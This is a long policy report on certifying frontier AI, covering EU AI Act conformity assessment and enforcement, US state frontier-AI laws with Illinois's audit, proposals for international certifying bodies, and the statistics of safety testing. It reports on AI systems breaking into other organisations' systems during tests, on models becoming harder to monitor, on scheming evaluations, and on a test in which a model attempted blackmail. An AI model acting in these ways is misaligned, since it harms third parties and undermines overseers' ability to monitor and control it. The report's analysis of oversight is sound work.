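EU product law sets essential requirements, which state the result a product must achieve. Machinery makers, for instance, must protect people from dangerous moving parts. The law leaves details, such as how wide a gap in a guard may be at a given distance from the blade, to standards. Engineers work these out mostly through CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies.

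The European Commission can then publish a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Once it does, manufacturers that follow the standard gain a presumption of conformity (Product Compliance Institute, *EU: New EN standards for machinery*, 2025). The authorities assume that their machines meet the requirements the standard covers, and an inspector who disagrees must show what is wrong. A manufacturer may instead design the guard its own way, but then it must prove in its own documents that the guard is safe enough.

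Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. In ISO/IEC terms, the supplier is vouching for its own product. For some riskier products, the manufacturer must first go to a notified body, an assessor that an EU member state has designated. The visible difference is at most a four-digit number beside the mark, which shoppers rarely notice.

### Who assesses a high-risk AI system

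The AI Act uses this method for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are safety components of products that already need an outside check, such as medical devices. Others are used for listed purposes, including biometrics, hiring, education, credit and policing. The essential requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

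Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the type of system determines who assesses it. The dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
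| Other uses on the list, such as ranking job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU product law, such as medical devices | Whoever that product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will therefore assess itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the essential requirements, and checks that it designed and developed the software as the documents describe. It then signs the declaration and adds the CE mark, and no outsider has to read the documents before employers start using the software.

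A notified body would examine much more. It can inspect the training and testing data and, if other checks are not enough, demand access to the trained model. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for systems on the list and up to five for AI in products. The EU will therefore have third-party certificates for AI systems such as face recognition and medical scanners, but not for frontier developers.

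The AI Act relies heavily on self-assessment partly because there are too few assessors. The Commission can later extend assessment by notified bodies to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether enough qualified bodies exist. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices and similar products may also check the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for such products apply, so it mainly gives these bodies time to qualify under the Act.

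The Act also requires a new assessment when a system is substantially modified. But if a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider described in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A certifier of frontier developers could adopt this rule, which would work well for a planned monthly update but badly for a new ability that nobody predicted.

### One standard in three and a half years

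The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. According to a presentation from the Council of the EU, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later moved to August 2026.

In July 2026, CEN and CENELEC finished the first standard, EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems. The Commission reviewed the standard and published its reference in the Official Journal, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

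CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything". This overstates its importance, because the standard covers quality management systems, the part of the law closest to what standards bodies already knew how to write. Standards on the harder subjects are unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft for comment in May 2026, as was the cybersecurity standard, for which CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of January 2027. If the rules applied today, a maker of face recognition software would have no harmonised standards for most of the requirements and would have to go to a notified body.

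On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her concern is reasonable, because committee members rather than elected politicians write the standards, and a vague requirement such as "appropriate" accuracy gets most of its practical meaning from them.

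The postponement was probably unavoidable, since companies cannot easily comply with requirements that nobody has explained. But a company that puts the first unit of a system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling it without an assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. The extra 16 months for systems on the list therefore give companies more time to start selling systems that may never need an assessment.

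The EU has produced one harmonised standard since May 2023, even with a binding law, a formal request and two established standards bodies. Drafting standards for an international certificate for frontier developers would probably take longer.

### Why a frontier model gets no CE mark

The EU left general-purpose AI models outside conformity assessment because they have no single intended purpose. The maker of a hiring tool can work out how accurate it needs to be and who would suffer from its mistakes. This is harder for a model that may write a poem for one user and plan a chemical experiment for the next. Companies that provide general-purpose models instead have a separate set of duties, which began to apply in August 2025.

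Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model, including with tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that come from developing, releasing or using it;
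- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it.

These duties resemble the safety items in the Hiroshima Code, but they are binding. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts gave the Commission in July 2025, describes how to carry out the duties. A company that signs the chapter on safety and security writes a framework for managing systemic risk and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses such risk. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it can show that the model is about as safe as an earlier one or it cannot find qualified evaluators.

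Parts of the Code are precise enough for an auditor to use, such as the commitment on who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) breaks this responsibility into four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. The company must describe who does each job and give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The paper turns the four jobs into a checklist. An auditor could ask, for example, whether the person who owns the risk of a cyberattack could get computing time for another week of tests when the product team wanted to launch.

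The Code is less precise on the most important matter, how much systemic risk is acceptable. Companies must define an acceptable level in advance, but they choose it themselves. Two developers with different tolerances for risk could therefore both follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

Following the Code also has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard. The legislators confirmed in the Omnibus that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A company may still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and one that did not sign has to do so by other means. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not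 sign.

In principle, standards bodies could write harmonised standards for general-purpose models too, and companies that followed them would gain the presumption of conformity, but no such standards exist yet. Until they do, a frontier developer that sends its report to the AI Office receives nothing it could show to a bank or a foreign government. The AI Office may have found no problem with the report or may not have checked it.

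When a company builds a high-risk system, such as hiring software, on a frontier model, the finished product carries a CE mark even though the model, its most complicated component, never went through a conformity assessment of its own. The company must assess the whole system, including the model, but it relies on documents from the model's developer because it cannot repeat months of testing on a model it reaches only over the internet.

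A frontier developer could face an official check before sale in one narrow case, when it builds a high-risk system on its own model and the law requires a third-party assessment of that system. The Commission is responsible for that assessment.

### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and order corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

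The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to evaluate models before release. This power differs from licensing because the Act does not require a developer to wait for the AI Office's evaluation before releasing a model.

In July, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. That is enough to examine a few models closely, but not to follow every update from every large developer. The EU's legislators seem to have noticed the shortage, because in the Omnibus they called on the Commission to give the office enough permanent experts.

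The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as the 29th. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler gives the 24th, which is probably more reliable because he represents model providers before the authorities. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. Another concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mätzler also reports, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, that the office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

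Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to *KI-Angriffe*, an agency report on the Swiss site Persoenlich.com. She also said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude attacked three other organisations during tests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission had the replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur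 OpenAI et Anthropic*.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in early December, cites unnamed sources who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. As of early December, the Commission has announced no fine and no formal case against a frontier developer.

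If the Commission opens a case, the two companies may argue that the incidents happened during research. The AI Act exempts models developed "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and it has a wider exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market. But the duty to assess systemic risks expressly includes risks from development, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption covers internal tests, European law will have the same gap as a licence that applies only at public release.

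Three civil society groups complained in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as those about computing power and test results, and to use its full powers, up to removing a model from the market. Their description is mostly right, because no rule obliges the Commission to check any particular claim. It does have the power to check almost anything a developer reports, which the OECD lacks for Hiroshima reports.

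### Three state laws and one audit

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI developers with mostly the same wording. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended this year, takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), enacted in July.

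MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions and requirements of these three acts nearly identical. It also reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns of an emerging patchwork of state laws, but the warning fits AI law in general better than these acts.

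The main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models and govern themselves. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

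Some information goes to state officials but not to the public. Illinois requires large developers to send its emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). California has a similar rule.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. California and Illinois shorten the limit to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and clear signs of a greater risk of catastrophe, so it might not include a case where a model broke into another company's computers during a test but hurt nobody.

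Only Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure towards independent verification. In California and New York, readers can compare a developer's framework with what becomes public, and officials can investigate suspicions, but neither state requires an outside review of the company's records. California's newer law on verification organisations, SB 813, lets developers choose whether to hire one.

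From 1 January 2028, an independent third party must audit each large developer in Illinois every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send them to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The act also specifies what access the auditor gets and how long the parties must keep the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

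The audit checks whether the developer complies with its own framework. If the framework commits the developer to testing whether a model can help with biological weapons before every major release, the auditor can pick a model, ask for the test report, and check that it was finished before the release date. Few readers of a Hiroshima report could do this. But the auditor does not judge whether the framework is strict enough, and the act only requires the framework to cover certain subjects, including security and outside evaluations, without setting a minimum level of safety for any of them. A yearly audit is also better at finding repeated lapses than at stopping a single dangerous release.

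The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can seek them. Even for a developer that barely exceeds the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue, a fifth of a 3% fine. A developer may worry more about publication, because a report stating that it skipped tests it had promised could influence customers, insurers and courts.

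Other governments can still learn a good deal from Illinois. By the end of 2028, several audits of frontier developers, probably by different auditors, should be public. Readers will be able to see how much the auditors examined and how much the developers redacted, which is evidence no government has had before.

### Five arrangements compared

In 2028 a large American developer could have a Hiroshima report on the OECD's website, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a model report at the AI Office and an Illinois audit, and could use much of the same paperwork for all four. None of these documents would independently confirm that a particular model had met a safety threshold set by someone other than the developer. A licence could do so if the government had set the threshold. EU conformity assessment comes close for a medical device, because a notified body checks the device against legal requirements.

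| | What it examines | Who assesses | When | Access to evidence | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima report | An organisation's practices, as it describes them | The organisation itself; the OECD checks only completeness | Whenever the organisation files, with yearly updates invited | The OECD sees the answers and links | No penalty |
| Private certificate | Whatever the certificate's scope names, such as a management system | A private certifier | Before the certificate, then usually every year | What the developer agrees to show | It gets no certificate or loses it, but can still sell |
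| Licence | A model, or the developer's right to train or release it | A government, perhaps with private assessors | Before training or release | What the law compels, plus the government's own secrets | Going ahead is unlawful |
| EU conformity assessment | A high-risk AI system, but not a general-purpose model | The provider or a notified body | Before sale, and after a substantial modification | A notified body can see documents, data and, if necessary, the trained model | The system cannot lawfully go on sale |
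| Statutory audit in Illinois | Whether a large developer follows its own framework | An independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | What the act requires the developer to provide | The findings become public, and the Attorney General can seek a fine for violations |

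## International bodies that would certify countries or developers

The EU can fine a foreign developer that sells its models in Europe, but it has little power over one that trains a dangerous model elsewhere and keeps it for its own use. Thieves could still steal that model and use it against European hospitals. Governments may also go easy on AI companies for fear of losing them to countries with weaker rules. Several authors have therefore proposed an international body to check that developers everywhere are competently supervised. They disagree about whether it should assess governments or companies, and about what a country should lose by refusing to take part.

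### The International AI Organization

The most detailed plan for certifying countries is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), written by 12 researchers, two of them at Microsoft. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would write minimum standards for overseeing advanced AI and certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)". The plan leaves out systems that a government builds for its military or intelligence services, because agreements on weapons usually take much longer.

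To earn a certificate, a country would have to put the standards into law and show that it can enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch a version with three kinds of licence:

- for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, with information about the training going to the national regulator beforehand;
- for each company that trains large models, which would have to demonstrate good security and a record of following the rules;
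- for each data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which would have to account for the chips, protect the models and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

The data centre licence matters most for countries that have no frontier developer. A company could rent computers there to train a model, and a thief could use computers there to run a stolen model, which takes far less computing power than training one.

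The threshold for models is only an example, and regulators would have to revise it as training methods improve. It is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the one in California, New York and Illinois. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) finds that thresholds in other proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so even people who want an agreement differ by up to a factor of 10,000 on where to set the threshold.

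The IAIO would have no power to punish anyone. Instead, certified countries would ban imports of goods that contain or were made with AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

In the stronger version of the plan, a country must enact these bans to get its own certificate. Governments are often reluctant to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because they would lose trade and each would rather leave the punishment to others. If the bans were already law, they would take effect unless governments acted to change them. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one major market left, others could drop their bans too.

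### How a country could lose its certificate

Suppose a country's AI developers sell $10 billion of services abroad each year, and meeting the IAIO's standards would cost the country $2 billion a year, mostly through delayed releases. If it stays out, it loses its sales to certified countries. It has no financial reason to join if those sales are a tenth of its AI exports, or $1 billion, but it would join if they were half, or $5 billion.

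Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the scheme could begin with a few major players. For Norvia, those players would have to include some of its biggest customers.

Norvia passes the licensing laws and hires inspectors. The IAIO's auditors read the laws and interview the inspectors. They also review a sample of licence applications to see whether the regulator ever refused one or demanded changes. They are satisfied, and Norvia gets its certificate.

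Two years later Alder starts training a very large model without a licence. A data centre reports this to the regulator, as the law requires, but a minister is worried about jobs and asks the regulator to wait. The auditors find the report on their next visit and give Norvia six months to act. Norvia fines Alder a trivial amount, and the IAIO withdraws the certificate.

Hospitals in certified countries now have to stop using both Alder's and Birch's models, although Birch has broken no rule. A foreign carmaker that put Birch's voice assistant in its dashboards must replace it before exporting the cars to certified countries. If the chip ban also applies, neither developer can buy new chips from those countries. Norvia gets its certificate back only when the auditors are convinced that its regulator will act next time.

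This is hard on Birch, but it gives Birch a strong reason to press the government to restrain Alder before the auditors arrive. The import ban would be difficult to enforce, however, because a customs officer can't tell which model helped write a car's software, and anyone can download a model whose files are already public. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect that governments would have to adapt their export rules.

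### Audits in aviation, shipping and finance

Three organisations already assess countries in much this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees aviation and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to governments. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, makes its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities and gives them one of two ratings. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, Category 1 means the authority licenses and oversees airlines in accordance with ICAO's standards, and Category 2 means it does not. The FAA can keep a failing country's airlines out of the United States, and China and the EU have related policies.

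ICAO also helps countries improve. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined its staff in training people there. The IAIO would need to do the same, since few governments have people who can judge a frontier model.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits governments on shipping, including as flag states, the countries where owners register their ships. If a state stops complying with key standards, foreign ports can detain its ships or turn them away. Shipping is a useful comparison for AI because owners can often choose where to register a ship, much as an AI company may be able to choose where to train a model.

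The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, deals with money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors read a country's laws and judge whether the authorities achieve 11 defined outcomes. FATF has a black list and a "grey list", which FATF (2026) describes as countries that have committed to fix strategic weaknesses within agreed deadlines and are under increased monitoring until they do. Banks elsewhere may treat customers from a listed country with more suspicion, so a listing can harm the country even if no government imposes a penalty. FATF is the closest precedent for the Hiroshima process because it also began as a G7 initiative and now assesses countries far beyond the G7.

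The evidence that such audits work is mixed. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times more passengers. But aircraft improved enormously over that period, and ICAO only began its universal safety audits in 1999, so most of the decline probably had other causes.

Trager and colleagues also report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is better evidence because it measures compliance with the standards the assessors check. It does not show that criminals launder less money, and they acknowledge that FATF's effectiveness is hard to assess and that researchers disagree about it.

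A 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that international treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, but that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to succeed. This gives some support for tying an AI certificate to trade. However, governments may comply with trade agreements mainly because they want the trade, so adding an import ban to a safety agreement they do not want may not work as well.

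A well-regarded national regulator can also approve a dangerous product, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Auditors can find missing staff or ignored reports at a regulator far more easily than they can find a single bad decision, which could be catastrophic with AI.

The auditors would also need to look beyond a country's written laws. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, the ranking of national AI governance, gives a country the third of five grades on AI agents if it has any policy arrangement specific to them. The top two grades also require regulatory action. Norvia had the right laws and its regulator had acted in the past, so it might well have kept a high grade while the regulator ignored Alder.

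### Altman's forum

The IAIO would push countries to be careful by threatening them with the loss of customers. In July 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed in the Financial Times that they be rewarded for care with access to the best models. ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* gives a detailed account in Portuguese.

Altman wants the United States to lead an international forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would set standards, publish impartial analysis of what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, and oversee laboratories so that commercial pressure does not push them into an unsafe race. Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would receive advanced AI. Altman compares the forum to the bodies responsible for aviation safety, financial standards and nuclear energy. He expects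 that without it, countries will impose their own patchwork of restrictions.

ECO reports that the arrangement would include certification, but it is unclear whether countries or laboratories would be certified. The forum would resemble the IAIO if countries were certified, but if laboratories were, it would be an international auditor of companies, including Altman's.

The offer would appeal to countries that have no frontier developer, because they have few AI exports to lose but a lot to gain from reliable access. They would have to trust the United States to honor it. By the time Altman's article appeared, Anthropic had reached an agreement with Washington and restored one of the two models it had to withdraw from foreign users in June. Neither the withdrawal nor the agreement had anything to do with how well other countries regulated AI. A member of the forum could therefore meet every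 standard and still lose access, unless the United States gave up some of its freedom to impose such restrictions.

ECO argues that Altman's wish to spread the benefits of AI is in tension with the central role he gives to the United States. His partial answer is that elected representatives should set the rules, rather than a few companies in San Francisco. But citizens of other member countries do not elect the US government. OpenAI would also gain from the forum, since members would be customers for its models.

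The voluntary standards that OpenAI proposed in September would be much easier for governments to accept, but a country that ignored them would not necessarily lose anything.

### Belfield's agency and the supply of chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes using access to chips as an incentive for countries to comply with international AI standards. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an International AI Agency that would write standards, monitor compliance and help countries share in the technology's benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. This would work like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries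 do not export nuclear material to states that fall short of the IAEA's safeguards.

Only a handful of countries would have to cooperate for the agreement to work. Many steps in producing the best chips each depend on a single company, and Belfield says these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The chips also go out of date quickly, so a country that fails an assessment can't rely for long on the chips it already has. He estimates that the agreement would affect fewer than one in 400,000 chips, and none that an ordinary business needs for its laptops.

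The agency would monitor companies and data centres as well as national rules. Belfield proposes that it start by comparing what companies publish with their own policies, the law and the findings of independent testers. Later, it could send coded challenges to chips to check whether somebody was using them for an undeclared training run, without learning anything about the work itself. Inspectors might eventually visit the largest data centres and examine a few randomly chosen chips for tampering. He regards this as a distant goal, since the IAEA took 13 years to agree on its model for inspections.

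Critics of the comparison with nuclear energy had already argued that governments disagreed about how dangerous AI was, that software, unlike uranium, is intangible, and that the IAEA had failed in any case. Belfield answers that tests by government institutes will supply evidence about the danger, that training a frontier model takes huge, visible data centres, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable.

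Belfield's answer about software is convincing for training a model but not for running a finished one, because someone who steals a model can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than training required. He also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power, and says his scheme would make much less sense if developers found a way to make progress with less.

He acknowledges further drawbacks. Countries would have a reason to smuggle chips or build their own, those shut out might resent a system run by the countries already ahead, and relations with China could get worse. He replies that existing US export controls already have these effects, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way back in. That reply is fair for countries already under the controls, but it would not reassure a country that can buy chips freely today.

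### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Hindustan Times, 22 political leaders backed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, as well as the president of the European Commission. An earlier press report gave the number as 20 countries. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed.

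The leaders want developers to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has trusted experts who can evaluate AI. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when a model crosses a defined capability threshold. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the idea.

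The leaders did not define the thresholds or say what the new institution would verify, and their statement is not binding. The institution could inspect companies, as Belfield wants, check governments, as the IAIO would, or only confirm that developers had published their reports.

| | Whom it would assess | What a country could gain or lose | Who would start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO | Governments, and companies if their government asks | Sales of AI products to certified countries, and perhaps chips | A group of willing states |
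| Altman's forum | AI laboratories, and probably member countries | Access to advanced models | The United States |
| Belfield's agency | National rules, companies and data centres | Access to advanced chips | Probably the United States and its allies |
| The leaders' institution | Undecided | Undecided | UN members |

### Certifying countries or companies

ICAO has 193 member countries, many with their own airlines, so it saves a great deal of work by auditing regulators instead of airlines. Frontier AI has only a dozen or so developers, most of them in the United States or China. An international body could examine all of them in less time than it would take to audit a hundred governments, most of which supervise no frontier developer.

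A national certificate would also reveal little about individual companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all share the American one, so a foreign bank could not use it to choose between them.

Withdrawing a country's certificate would be an even bigger problem. If the IAIO withdrew the United States' certificate, European businesses would lose ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at once. European governments would be very reluctant to let that happen, and the US government would know it. A threat to withdraw a single company's certificate would be more credible, because its customers could move to a rival.

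The incentives that Altman and Belfield propose have a related weakness. Withholding models or chips would put pressure on almost every country except the United States, which has the most frontier developers, already has the models, and designs many of the chips. Of these penalties, only an import ban by other large markets could hurt American developers, and it would also hurt the countries that imposed it.

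There are still good reasons to assess governments. An international body can't search an office or fine a company unless a state gives it that power. A certified government would also be responsible for developers too new to be on any list, and for data centres that foreigners use.

Certifying countries can also be combined with certifying individual companies. In aviation, the FAA rates countries, while the EU can ban individual airlines. According to a 2025 EU regulation, the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL reports to the Commission on alert messages about banned carriers. Trager and colleagues would let the IAIO monitor companies directly when a government asked for help, though the government would still impose any penalty. This would spare smaller countries the cost of building their own agency, and other countries might trust the result more. Hans Blix, a former head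 of the IAEA, made this point by comparing its inspections to a lift company's, because people would have less faith in a sign saying the building's owner had checked the lift.

Scholefield and colleagues go further, proposing that an international network of government AI institutes audit developers' models, security and management. The network could pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable. Auditing developers suits an industry with so few companies better than certifying countries does, but each government would have to let foreign officials take part in pausing work at one of its most valuable companies.

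### Secrets, rival governments and time

Governments worry that international inspectors would learn how the best models work and pass it on. The IAIO's designers reply that national regulators would do the close inspections and keep the details within the country, but they concede that the standards themselves could reveal secrets. If an American developer found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, the IAIO ought to lower its computing threshold, but the United States would have to reveal that the method exists to justify the change.

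Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's handling of national intelligence. Only a few IAEA staff see it, and a government can share it privately with the director general. A government could also recommend a standard without giving its reasons, though others would then be less likely to adopt it. Trager and colleagues expect these measures to reduce the problem but not solve it.

Rival powers could also try to use the organisation against each other. The IAEA is easier to run because the nuclear powers share an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but they compete in AI. The IAEA reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues think a similar arrangement might keep the leading AI countries in the IAIO. They would balance this with seats for other countries and for civil society, and they are open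 to an independent non-profit organisation outside the UN. Even with these measures, the United States and China might not both join.

A country that lost its certificate might complain that the import bans break world trade rules. The IAIO's designers answer that those rules allow measures to protect life, health and national security, as long as governments do not use them to discriminate arbitrarily or protect their own industries. This defence would be stronger if the IAIO applied the same standards to everyone than if its founders certified one another and refused to certify their competitors.

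A government could also escape the rules by moving its riskiest work into a military programme, which the IAIO would not cover. The designers of the IAIO believe that private companies lead the field and that experience with them would help later agreements on military AI. But auditors might not be able to tell how large this gap in coverage was. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because the rules are often unpublished, so an outsider cannot tell a secret rule from the absence of one.

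In 2023 Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the structure of the IAIO within six months of a global summit. They pointed to 1944, when 52 governments negotiated the treaty that created ICAO in about a month. Those governments had much more reason to hurry, because their airlines could not fly freely across borders without an agreement, whereas AI companies already sell their models around the world without one. In 2026 the 22 leaders were still asking UN members to explore whether to create an institution.

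## Whether an assessor can establish that a developer is safe

Any certifying body, national or international, would need assessors who can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. An assessor can use ordinary auditing to find out whether one employee could copy a model's files without a colleague's approval, or whether the company ran the tests it promised. Predicting how a model will behave next month is much harder, especially once millions of people use it and some of them try to make it do harm.

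Supporters of certification mostly accept this and want certificates to make limited claims. Brundage and colleagues, for example, would have auditors state how much confidence each audit deserves and which assumptions it rests on. Critics worry, as Brinsa (2026) writes in *Safe, as They See It*, that readers may take a certificate as a guarantee that a model is safe in every setting where somebody later uses it. A certificate can describe what the model did in a specified test, but it cannot support that guarantee.

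Some critics doubt the tests too. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs such tests itself. The institute found that many studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly does things its makers do not want, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. José Hernández-Orallo, a Cambridge researcher, told Transformer that AI evaluation was "in disarray". He is also listed as a co-author on Brundage and colleagues' paper, which is consistent with his criticism because AI companies can badly need auditing even if the auditors' tools are still poor.

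### What 300 clean tests prove

A failed safety test proves that a model can behave unsafely. Anthropic's researchers once got a model to attempt blackmail by inventing an office scenario and removing its other options one at a time. This showed that the model could attempt blackmail, but not how often it would.

A clean record is harder to interpret. Suppose an assessor gives a model 300 separate chances to help with a cyberattack, and it refuses every time. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The assessor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For *n* clean trials, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

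A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 trials cannot show that. The assessor would need three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one in a million. That is feasible for questions a model answers in seconds, but not for AI agents that work alone for hours. The runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems this year took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Three million runs of 10 hours each would take one copy of a model more than 3,400 years. A thousand copies working at once would need over three years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

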